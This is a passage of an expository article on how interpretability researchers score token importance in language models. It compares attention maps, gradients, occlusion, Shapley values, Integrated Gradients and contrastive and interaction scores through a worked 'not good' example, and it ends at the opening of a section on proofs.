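# Evidence for Token Importance and Semantic Focus in Interpretability Research

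## What it means to say that a token is important

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs. For language models, much of this research examines which input words affected an answer and whether the model responded to their meaning. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers score each input token for its effect on an output and often show the scores as a heatmap, which shades higher-scoring tokens more strongly in the text. Token importance is how much a token matters to a specified output, under a stated definition of mattering. Semantic focus is the further claim that the output, or some state inside the model, depends on what the text means and not only on its wording, position or format.

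Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, printed a heatmap of this kind over a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time". Their classifier was a recurrent network, an older design than the one behind current chatbots. It gave the review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the shading picked out *waste*. Suppose a paper printed the picture with the caption "the model focuses on sentiment words". The caption could mean any of these:

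- The model gave *waste* a high attention weight, a number it computes on the way to its answer.
- The score would have been different without *waste*.
- The model used the meaning of *waste*, so that a synonym would have had the same effect and a mention of waste disposal would not.
- A reader who looks at the picture finds it sensible.

Each of these can be true without the others. Jain and Wallace computed a very different set of attention weights for the same review, with the emphasis on *was*, and the classifier still returned 0.01. The high weight on *waste* was therefore real but not necessary for the score. This comparison doesn't show whether the word itself was necessary, because it changed the weights and not the text. Deleting *waste* would help to show that, but not whether the classifier used the word's meaning, since a classifier that had only learned to associate the string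 *waste* with negative reviews would respond to the deletion too. Anyone who knows English expects *waste* to count against a film, and would find the picture sensible even if a random number generator had put the shading there.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and claims about a token's importance can refer to several different parts of a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state at that token's position. The state then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the state by adding the output of an attention block, which brings in information from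 other positions, and the output of a feedforward block, which works only on that position.

An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For position $i$, a head assigns an attention weight $a_{i,j}$ between 0 and 1 to every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the weights sum to 1. The head then adds this to the state at $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stressed that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. A heatmap of attention weights shows only the $a_{i,j}$, but a position with a large weight can contribute almost nothing if the vector $x_j W_{OV}$ is small.

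The importance of a position can also differ from the importance of the word printed there, because after the first layer the state at that position contains information from earlier tokens. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards, and found a direction in the residual stream that tracks whether text is positive or negative. Erasing that direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%. A map of the middle layers that highlighted commas could therefore be accurate about the model, even though most readers would assume it was an error.

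After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by an output matrix. The result is a logit, a raw score, for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Anyone who claims that a token is important has to specify which quantity it affects. For example, an input token that raises the logits of "good" and "bad" by the same amount affects both logits but not the odds between them. Those odds depend only on the difference between the logits, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

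### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that shades random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, distrust the odd ones, and so get better at their task, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the model decided. The case is artificial, since the system would have to know which answers were right, but Jacovi and Goldberg's point applies more widely, because any correlation between plausible explanations and correct answers will help users, whether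 or not the explanations are faithful.

They propose two rules for testing faithfulness. People should not rate the explanations, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests also should not compare heatmaps with human labels for the right answer or the right reasons, because those labels record how a person would decide, and the model may have decided differently, most obviously when its answer was wrong. The argument against human judges is strong for an ordinary trained model but weaker for a model that a researcher has built so that one known token decides the output.

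A heatmap can be tested by erasing tokens. If the shaded tokens matter most, erasing them should change the model's output, and erasing the palest ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption can easily fail in language. In "not good", for example, the effect of each word depends on the other. Other tests assume that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning, or that a model uses similar reasoning whenever it gives similar answers to similar inputs. Tests based on these assumptions are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than that it is faithful, because a single counterexample is enough to show unfaithfulness, while confirming faithfulness would require checking a vast number of inputs.

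Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to be unfaithful in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model. They therefore call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. Four years later, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* and found that the field still had no agreed measure of faithfulness. Researchers typically used a single test, and different studies often reached incompatible findings.

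### Qualitative and formal evidence

Much of the evidence for token importance has been qualitative, meaning that someone looked at examples, such as heatmaps or texts that strongly activate some part of a model, and judged them without a preset measure. Formal evidence is a result that follows from a stated definition, either as a proof or as a preset measurement that could have contradicted the claim.

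Several early methods for scoring inputs, developed on images, had only qualitative evidence behind them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces how researchers refined one method after another to make the maps of scores clearer. It quotes the 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, a method that averages scores over noisy copies of the input. That paper evaluated its maps visually because there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". The reason was fair, since nobody knew the true importance of a pixel, but a clearer map can be less accurate if the model actually responds to scattered and untidy parts of an image.

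Tigges and colleagues used both kinds of evidence and kept them separate. They first coloured running text by its position along their sentiment direction. The colours looked right even on the opening of a Harry Potter novel in French, although the direction came from 60 English adjectives. They called this analysis qualitative and no substitute for statistical tests. They then swapped the value along the direction between positive and negative reviews, and measured how far the model's preference moved between a positive and a negative continuation. One version of the direction moved it by 67% on reviews written to a template and by 22% on real ones, while a random direction moved it by less than half a percent on either. This comparison matters because the claim about sentiment would have failed if the random direction had done as well.

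A number is formal evidence for a claim only if it measures what the claim is about. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented case, an experimenter could measure the users' improvement to three decimal places and learn nothing about faithfulness. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary practice, in which a simple classifier trained on the states at layer 12 of a model predicts the sentiment of the text with 92% accuracy. This shows that sentiment can be extracted from that layer. But as Lyu and colleagues put it, "what is known" does not imply "what is used", so the result does not show whether the model uses that information.

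### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Later writers often call them the rungs of a ladder. Association is at the bottom and concerns what an observer sees. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactuals, at the top, concern what would have happened in a case that is already over. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Applied to tokens, the questions look like this:

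- **Association.** Do reviews that contain *waste* tend to get low scores? A researcher can run the classifier on a large pile of reviews and count. The word may simply keep company with others, such as *boring*, that bring the score down.
- **Intervention.** If someone replaces *waste* in many reviews, how does the score change on average? The researcher now sets the token and leaves its usual company in place, so *boring* can no longer account for the difference. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, has a similar test for a language model: change "France" to "Italy" in a question about capitals and check that the answer moves from Paris to Rome.
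- **Counterfactual.** This particular review scored 0.01. Would it have scored above 0.5 if *waste* had been absent and everything else had been as it was?

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, where their pilot audit found that many published claims can sound stronger than their evidence. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable for now, because verifying one requires an account of what stays fixed when one thing changes, and the ability to overwrite a state inside the network doesn't provide that account. This difficulty seems smaller for input tokens. If a model always picks its most probable next token, anyone can rerun it on the same review with one token changed and see what it would have produced, since there is no randomness to hold fixed. The larger problem is what "had been absent" means, because deleting *waste* leaves "what a of time", and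 any replacement adds its own meaning.

Chatbots commonly sample their answers at random, so two runs on the same prompt differ even when no token has changed. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) accounts for this by swapping a token for its nearest neighbours in embedding space, sampling many answers to each version of the prompt, and comparing the similarity of answers across versions with the similarity among answers to the original. The result is an interventional finding about the distribution of answers, and it does not establish what any one answer would have been if the token had been different.

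Attribution scores, the numbers behind most heatmaps, are hard to place on the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues classify them all as association. That seems too low for methods that compute scores by running the model on altered inputs, since the paper's own table of questions lists a changed prompt as an intervention. Even so, a high score from such a method does not establish the counterfactual claim that the token was necessary for the output.

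### What people use attributions for

The wording of these claims matters in practice because people act on the scores, for example to debug false statements. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) studies systems that answer from retrieved documents. It reports, from looking at a heatmap, that when a model invents something, the attributions for the invented token resemble those for linking words such as "the" and "which" more than those for content words.

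In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why language models, mainly small ones from the Qwen3 series, preferred a wrong token to a right one on standard benchmarks. They traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the input tokens. For each of 926 failures, they looked for the earliest wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer. They found such a pair in 41% of the mathematics failures but only 17% of the failures on long agentic tasks. Where they found a pair, they judged the method informative for some failures but not universally applicable.

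*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from an undesirable answer, such as a harmful one, and searches for the training examples most responsible for it, then for the words within them. A token's importance in the training data is a different quantity from its importance in the prompt, even when a heatmap shows both in the same colours.

Rauba and colleagues had in mind auditors who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. In their examples, a model giving legal advice should be sensitive to the alleged crime, but sensitivity to the person's name, which has no bearing on the advice, would be a reason to investigate. Lyu and colleagues cite research on models for recidivism, college admission and credit that relied on race or gender, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation could hide the reliance and lead users to believe that the model was harmless. A heatmap that left the name unshaded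 would mislead an auditor in the same way if the legal model relied on it.

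## Formal definitions of importance and how they disagree

Token importance has several formal definitions, and they can give the same word scores with opposite signs. A two-word phrase is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a toy classifier rates the sentiment of a phrase as

$$f(n, g) = -n + 2g - 3ng$$

Here $n$ is 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $g$ is the same for "good". Positive scores are favourable. The empty phrase scores 0, "not" alone scores −1, "good" alone scores +2, and "not good" scores −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. The −3 term applies only when both words are present, so it represents negation.

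"Good" alone scores 2 points higher than the empty phrase. The score to be explained is −2, for "not good", and there are several ways to define what "good" contributed to it.

### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly. It is $2 - 3n$ for "good" and $-1 - 3g$ for "not". In the full phrase, these equal −1 and −4.

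In a language model, the input that changes is a token's embedding, so the gradient for each token is a list of numbers and a researcher has to reduce it to one score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, describe two ways to do this. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values, which gives the size of the effect but not its direction. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

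$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

Both inputs in the toy example equal 1, so this gives −1 and −4 again.

Gradients measure only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input $x$, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so it assigns the input no importance, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about next-token prediction, where a token can have a gradient of zero even though a larger change to it would alter the predicted probability.

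Occlusion, or leave-one-out, makes the large change directly. It runs the model with and without token $i$ and takes the difference:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})$$

Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", so the occlusion score for "good" is −2 − (−1) = −1. Removing "not" leaves "good", so the score for "not" is −2 − 2 = −4. These scores match the gradients only because $f$ is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. If the last term were $-3n^2g$, $f$ would have the same values for all four phrases and occlusion would still give −4 for "not", but the gradient for "not" would be −7.

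The two occlusion scores add up to −5, although the phrase scores only 2 points below the empty one. Removing either word removes the negation, so occlusion counts the −3 twice. Scoring each word alone doesn't count it at all, and gives a total of +1. Occlusion can also give important words a score of 0. If either of two words in a review is enough to produce a high score, removing just one doesn't change the score, so both get 0.

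### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For text, the players are tokens, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens. The bracket is what $i$ adds to the tokens in $S$, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those tokens come before $i$ if all the tokens arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a token adds when it arrives.

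Two words can be added in two orders. "Good" contributes 2 if it is added first and −1 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. "Not" contributes −1 if it is added first and −4 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is −2.5. The two values sum to −2, as they should. Occlusion uses only the term in the formula where every other token is already present.

Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them for attribution:

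- Efficiency, which is the same as completeness: the scores add up to the full output minus the output with nothing present.
- Symmetry: two tokens that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if a function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The toy example shows how the proof works, because $f$ is a sum of three simple parts. The part $-n$ doesn't depend on "good", so the dummy axiom and efficiency assign the whole −1 to "not". They likewise assign the whole +2 to "good". Swapping the two words doesn't change $-3ng$, so symmetry and efficiency assign −1.5 to each. By additivity, the totals are −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 for "not" and 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 for "good". Any function of present and absent tokens can be split up like this, so the axioms allow only one attribution.

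Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the widely used SHAP software, derives the same formula from a different set of three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that an absent input gets no score. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, that input's score must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the uniqueness theorem with exact definitions and notes that the scores depend only on the model's outputs for the partly masked inputs.

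But the theorem takes those outputs as given, and computing them requires deciding what it means for a token to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main answers. The interventional choice replaces the absent tokens with reference values, such as the zeros in the calculation above. The conditional choice averages the model's output over real data that contain the present tokens. Suppose the data consist of "good" and "not good" in equal numbers. The average score is then 0. It stays at 0 given that "good" is present, because every phrase contains the word, but becomes −2 given that "not" is present. The conditional Shapley value is therefore 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". The classifier is the same as before, and the axioms still hold. The interventional scores describe what the classifier does with any combination of words, including ones that never occur, whereas the conditional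 scores describe what someone who knows the data can infer about the output from each word.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because the number of token sets doubles with every added token. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, after which researchers sample. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying these methods to language models, estimates that explaining a single output token takes at least a couple of hundred model calls. With 8 input tokens and 6 output tokens, a full explanation has 48 scores. The post also describes replacing a place name with another instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the score then measures how much that place matters compared with its replacement, not how much it matters that a place is named at all.

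### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a score that used gradients, which are cheap to compute, but did not vanish where a function is flat. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

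From a zero baseline in the toy example, $n$ and $g$ both rise from 0 to 1 together, so both equal $\alpha$ along the line. The two scores are

$$\text{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (2 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$$

$$\text{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 (-1 - 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = -1 - 1.5 = -2.5$$

In a language model, the calculation gives a score to every entry of every embedding, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

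They argued for the method from these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they are built.
- Completeness, which for Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.
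- Dummy and linearity, which correspond to the dummy and additivity axioms for Shapley values.
- Symmetry: if two inputs play the same role in the function and have equal values, both in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

These axioms do not determine integrated gradients as uniquely as Shapley's axioms determine the Shapley value. Any path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy all the axioms except possibly symmetry. A path that first switches on "not" and then "good" gives −1 to each word, while the opposite order gives +2 to "good" and −4 to "not". Both pairs sum to −2. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry. Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry, and averaging over all the paths that switch on one input at a time gives the Shapley value.

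Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on "not good" because each word appears at most once, as a plain factor, in each term of $f$. They differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the function is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the baseline is zero and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. The researchers considered it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

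Changing the last term to $-3n^2g$ leaves the classifier's score for every real phrase the same, because $n$ is always 0 or 1 in text. It changes the score only at points such as $n = 0.5$, which match no phrase. The Shapley values therefore stay at +0.5 for "good" and −2.5 for "not", while Integrated Gradients gives +1 and −3. In a language model too, the straight line between two embeddings runs through points that match no token, so Integrated Gradients scores partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it never receives.

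Another drawback of implementation invariance is that the scores cannot show which process a model used to reach its prediction, because two networks could compute the same function by different processes and would still get the same scores. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns that process. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the usual argument for invariance, that scores should not carry information about a network's architecture. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs.

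### The baseline

The total that completeness requires depends on the baseline. In the toy example, suppose the baseline already contains "not", so that $x' = (1, 0)$. Only $g$ changes along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives −1 to "good" and 0 to "not", for a total of −2 − (−1) = −1. This compares "not good" with "not", whereas the earlier calculation compared "not good" with nothing. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$, where moving the baseline changes the scores at (1, 1) from an even split to (0, 1).

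| Definition | "not" | "good" | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −1 | +2 | +1 | The change when the word is added to an empty phrase |
| Gradient, or gradient times input | −4 | −1 | −5 | The rate of change at the full phrase |
| Occlusion | −4 | −1 | −5 | The change from removing the word |
| Shapley value, zeros for absent words | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 | The average change over both orders of arrival |
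| Shapley value, conditional on the data | −2 | 0 | −2 | The average change in the expected score as each word becomes known |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 | The change built up along the line from the empty phrase |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline "not" | 0 | −1 | −1 | The change built up along the line from "not" |

The scores for "good" range from −1 to +2. All are correctly calculated from the same known function, but they are not interchangeable. Deleting "good" raises the function's output from −2 to −1, so it would be a mistake to infer from the word's Shapley value of +0.5 that deleting it lowers the output. It would also be a mistake to read the occlusion score as the word's share of the −2, because the occlusion scores do not add up to −2.

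Disagreements of this kind are common in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, path and definition of absence. Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, since impossibility theorems limit what attribution scores can do.

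Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for the toy phrase. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros. They admitted that it is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can represent a word with no importance. Other researchers have used the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, or the mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during training. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the mask token is better because the padding token's embedding is untrained and may by chance lie close to some words and far from others.

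*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested how neutral mask and padding tokens were by feeding them to a model with no other text. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, so masks were much closer to the neutral value of zero. At a length of one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, and neither was neutral. Attributions from either baseline would have satisfied completeness, but they would have summed to different totals. The baseline is also only one of several settings, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counted eight versions of Integrated Gradients from three two-way choices: the zero or mask baseline, probabilities or logits, and 100 or 1,000 steps.

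Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it and never learn to read a mask token as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a model trained with masks, and argues that autoregressive models have no comparable baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence either. The argument seems sound. A zero-baseline score for a chatbot isn't meaningless, but it compares the prompt with an input on which nobody knows what the model should do.

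### Generated text and the Attribution Contract

A classifier gives one output for each text. An autoregressive model writes its answer one token at a time, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the earlier words of an answer are outputs and inputs at once. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score for such a model has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things:

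- the score to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability
- what stays fixed, meaning which parts of the input keep their real values and take no part in the attribution
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage
- the generative process that produced it
- the eligible features, which are the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Nguyen's main example is a model that receives an instruction to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". If the output to explain is "noir" and every earlier token is eligible, Integrated Gradients puts most of the attribution on "Le chien est", because those words say a lot about what comes next. If the generated words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the attribution concentrates on "black". A third version explains the whole French sentence from the prompt. It uses the fact that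 the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer.

Scores computed with the generated words held fixed miss part of the prompt's effect. The word "French" in the instruction might get a low score for "noir" because "Le chien est" already shows that the sentence is in French. But the model would not have written those three words without "French" in the instruction. As Nguyen notes, the scores in this version add up to the prompt's contribution given the words already written. Explaining the whole sentence would capture more of the effect of "French", because nothing in French comes before "Le".

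The generative process matters because some language models do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked or noisy text and refines all of it in stages. A researcher could ask which words in the prompt led the model to name Paris as the capital of France. They could also ask at which stage that answer became fixed, and for that question the eligible features are stages, not tokens.

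Nguyen measured how much these choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline explained the logit of each token it wrote. With all earlier tokens eligible, the average shares of the attribution, ignoring signs, were:

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
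| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt, which holds general instructions | 10% |
| Template tokens, which mark the parts of the conversation | 36% |

Much of the template's share went to the text's opening marker, which carries no content. The question received a quarter, though a user would probably expect it to get the largest share.

Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. Keeping the model's own earlier tokens fixed gave a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking, and on average just over half of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same. Changing the score for the same output token had a similar effect, with correlations of 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

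Integrated Gradients can rank tokens differently for probability and log-probability, as in the last figure, even though the two always rise together. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so plain gradients would rank the tokens identically. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes, so points where the output token is already likely count for more in the sum for probability than in the sum for log-probability. The raw logit differs because it ignores the other tokens in the vocabulary, while the probability depends on them.

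Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading a map that includes the model's own words as if it showed what the prompt did. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and a heatmap for the invented word puts most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source document. The heatmap shows which tokens helped to predict the invented word, and nearby words nearly always help with that, so the document may still have contributed to the error. To find out what the document contributed, the researcher has to keep the earlier words of the summary fixed and score only the document. The two maps suggest different repairs, one to how the model continues its own text and the other to how it handles a passage in the source.

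The percentages should not be applied to other settings, because they come from one attribution method, mostly one model, and a small sample of short factual answers. Nguyen attributes the sample size to a limited computing budget. The model's own share could be quite different in an answer of several pages. The idea of a share also depends on completeness, which held poorly on this model. The result that rankings shift when a choice changes is better supported, because each comparison kept the model, method and questions the same. The framework does not specify which choices are right for a given purpose.

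### Why this token and not that one

One of the choices in the contract, the score to explain, can itself be a comparison. When a language model picks a word, it settles many things at once, including the part of speech, the tense and the topic, and a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig therefore explained why a model predicted a target token $a$ instead of an alternative $b$, which they call the foil. The occlusion version is

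$$\text{score}_i = \big[\ell_a(x) - \ell_a(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[\ell_b(x) - \ell_b(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the logits of the two tokens. A token that raises both by the same amount gets 0. Gradient times input works the same way, with the gradient of $\ell_a - \ell_b$ in place of the gradient of $\ell_a$.

In one example, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary importance scores for such a prediction usually favour the word just before it, here "from", which makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely but doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". The explanation for why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" pointed to "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking", it pointed to "stop", since people more often want to stop barking than walking. The most important word therefore depends on the foil, the alternative with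 which the prediction is compared.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with pairs of sentences in which grammar decides the next word. After "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong, and the evidence is "teenagers". Across 12 kinds of sentence, contrastive scores matched the grammatical evidence better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies here, because the comparison is valid only if the model relied on the word that a grammarian would point to.

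In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Accuracy rose to 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, and to 63.1% with occlusion and 64.6% with contrastive occlusion. The contrastive versions therefore added about 1.5 percentage points. They made a much larger difference to how useful participants found the explanations, at least for occlusion, where participants called 46.5% of the ordinary explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

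In their study of benchmark failures, Tan and colleagues used contrastive scores of this kind, with the corrected token as the foil. They kept a pair only if the model had preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit, to rule out rounding errors as the cause. They computed the scores with AttnLRP, which passes the logit difference backwards through the network layer by layer under special rules. They chose AttnLRP because it had done well in faithfulness tests. However, it does not strictly preserve the total from layer to layer, so its scores may not add up to the logit difference.

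### Scores for interacting tokens

All the scores so far give one number per token, and the −3 in the toy example belongs to neither word. Interaction scores keep it separate. For two tokens, the interaction is what the pair does beyond the sum of its parts:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = -2 + 1 - 2 + 0 = -3$$

The Shapley–Taylor index extends this to longer texts by averaging the same quantity over the sets of other tokens that may be present. In the example it gives −1 to "not", +2 to "good" and −3 to the pair, which matches the formula for $f$. Adding half of the −3 to each word's own value gives the Shapley values. A reader who sees only +0.5 for "good" cannot tell whether the word was weakly positive by itself or strongly positive and mostly cancelled by the interaction.

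Scores for single tokens can mislead even when they are accurate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-token methods assign positive scores to both "never" and "fails". These scores are correct in the sense that masking "never" makes the sentence negative, but they suggest that the model treats "fails" as positive, when the positive sentiment comes from the two words together.

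Interactions between words are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and far more triples, and earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20 inputs. Kang and colleagues assumed that only a few combinations matter in any one text, and designed patterns of masked words that let an algorithm find those few without testing every combination. This worked for inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences. On three datasets, the resulting formula predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-token methods. The method should do worse if a model's answer depends on many small interactions, because the assumption would then be false.

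*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how the presence of one token changes the score of another. In the toy example, the Shapley value of "good" is +2 without "not" and +0.5 with it, so the influence of "not" on "good" is −1.5. The influence of "good" on "not" is the same. With Integrated Gradients and the altered term $-3n^2g$, the influence of "not" on "good" is −1, while the influence of "good" on "not" is −2. In both cases, a token's individual effect plus the influences on it equals its ordinary score.

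Baniecki and colleagues contrast this with the older approach of applying an attribution method to its own output, which mixes interactions into individual effects. For the phrase "not good", repeating either the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients this way gives "good" an individual effect of 1.25, although the word adds 2 on its own.

Pramanik and colleagues also use second-order information, in the form of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of a function. Their score for a token combines it with a measure of how attention passes information to the predicted position and with the shift in the prediction when the token is masked. They say the Hessian term captures interactions, but their formula uses only the token's own block of the table, which measures how the token's own effect curves, not how two tokens combine. In the toy example, this block would be 0 for both words,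 and the interaction of −3 is in the part of the table that the formula leaves out.

Baniecki and colleagues applied their method to Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, and report that it found links such as "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan" in a prompt about a recipe. They describe these pairs as key to the model's comprehension, but the scores show only that masking one word changed the attribution of the other. They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts that would still need measurements of faithfulness.

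## What has been proved about attribution scores

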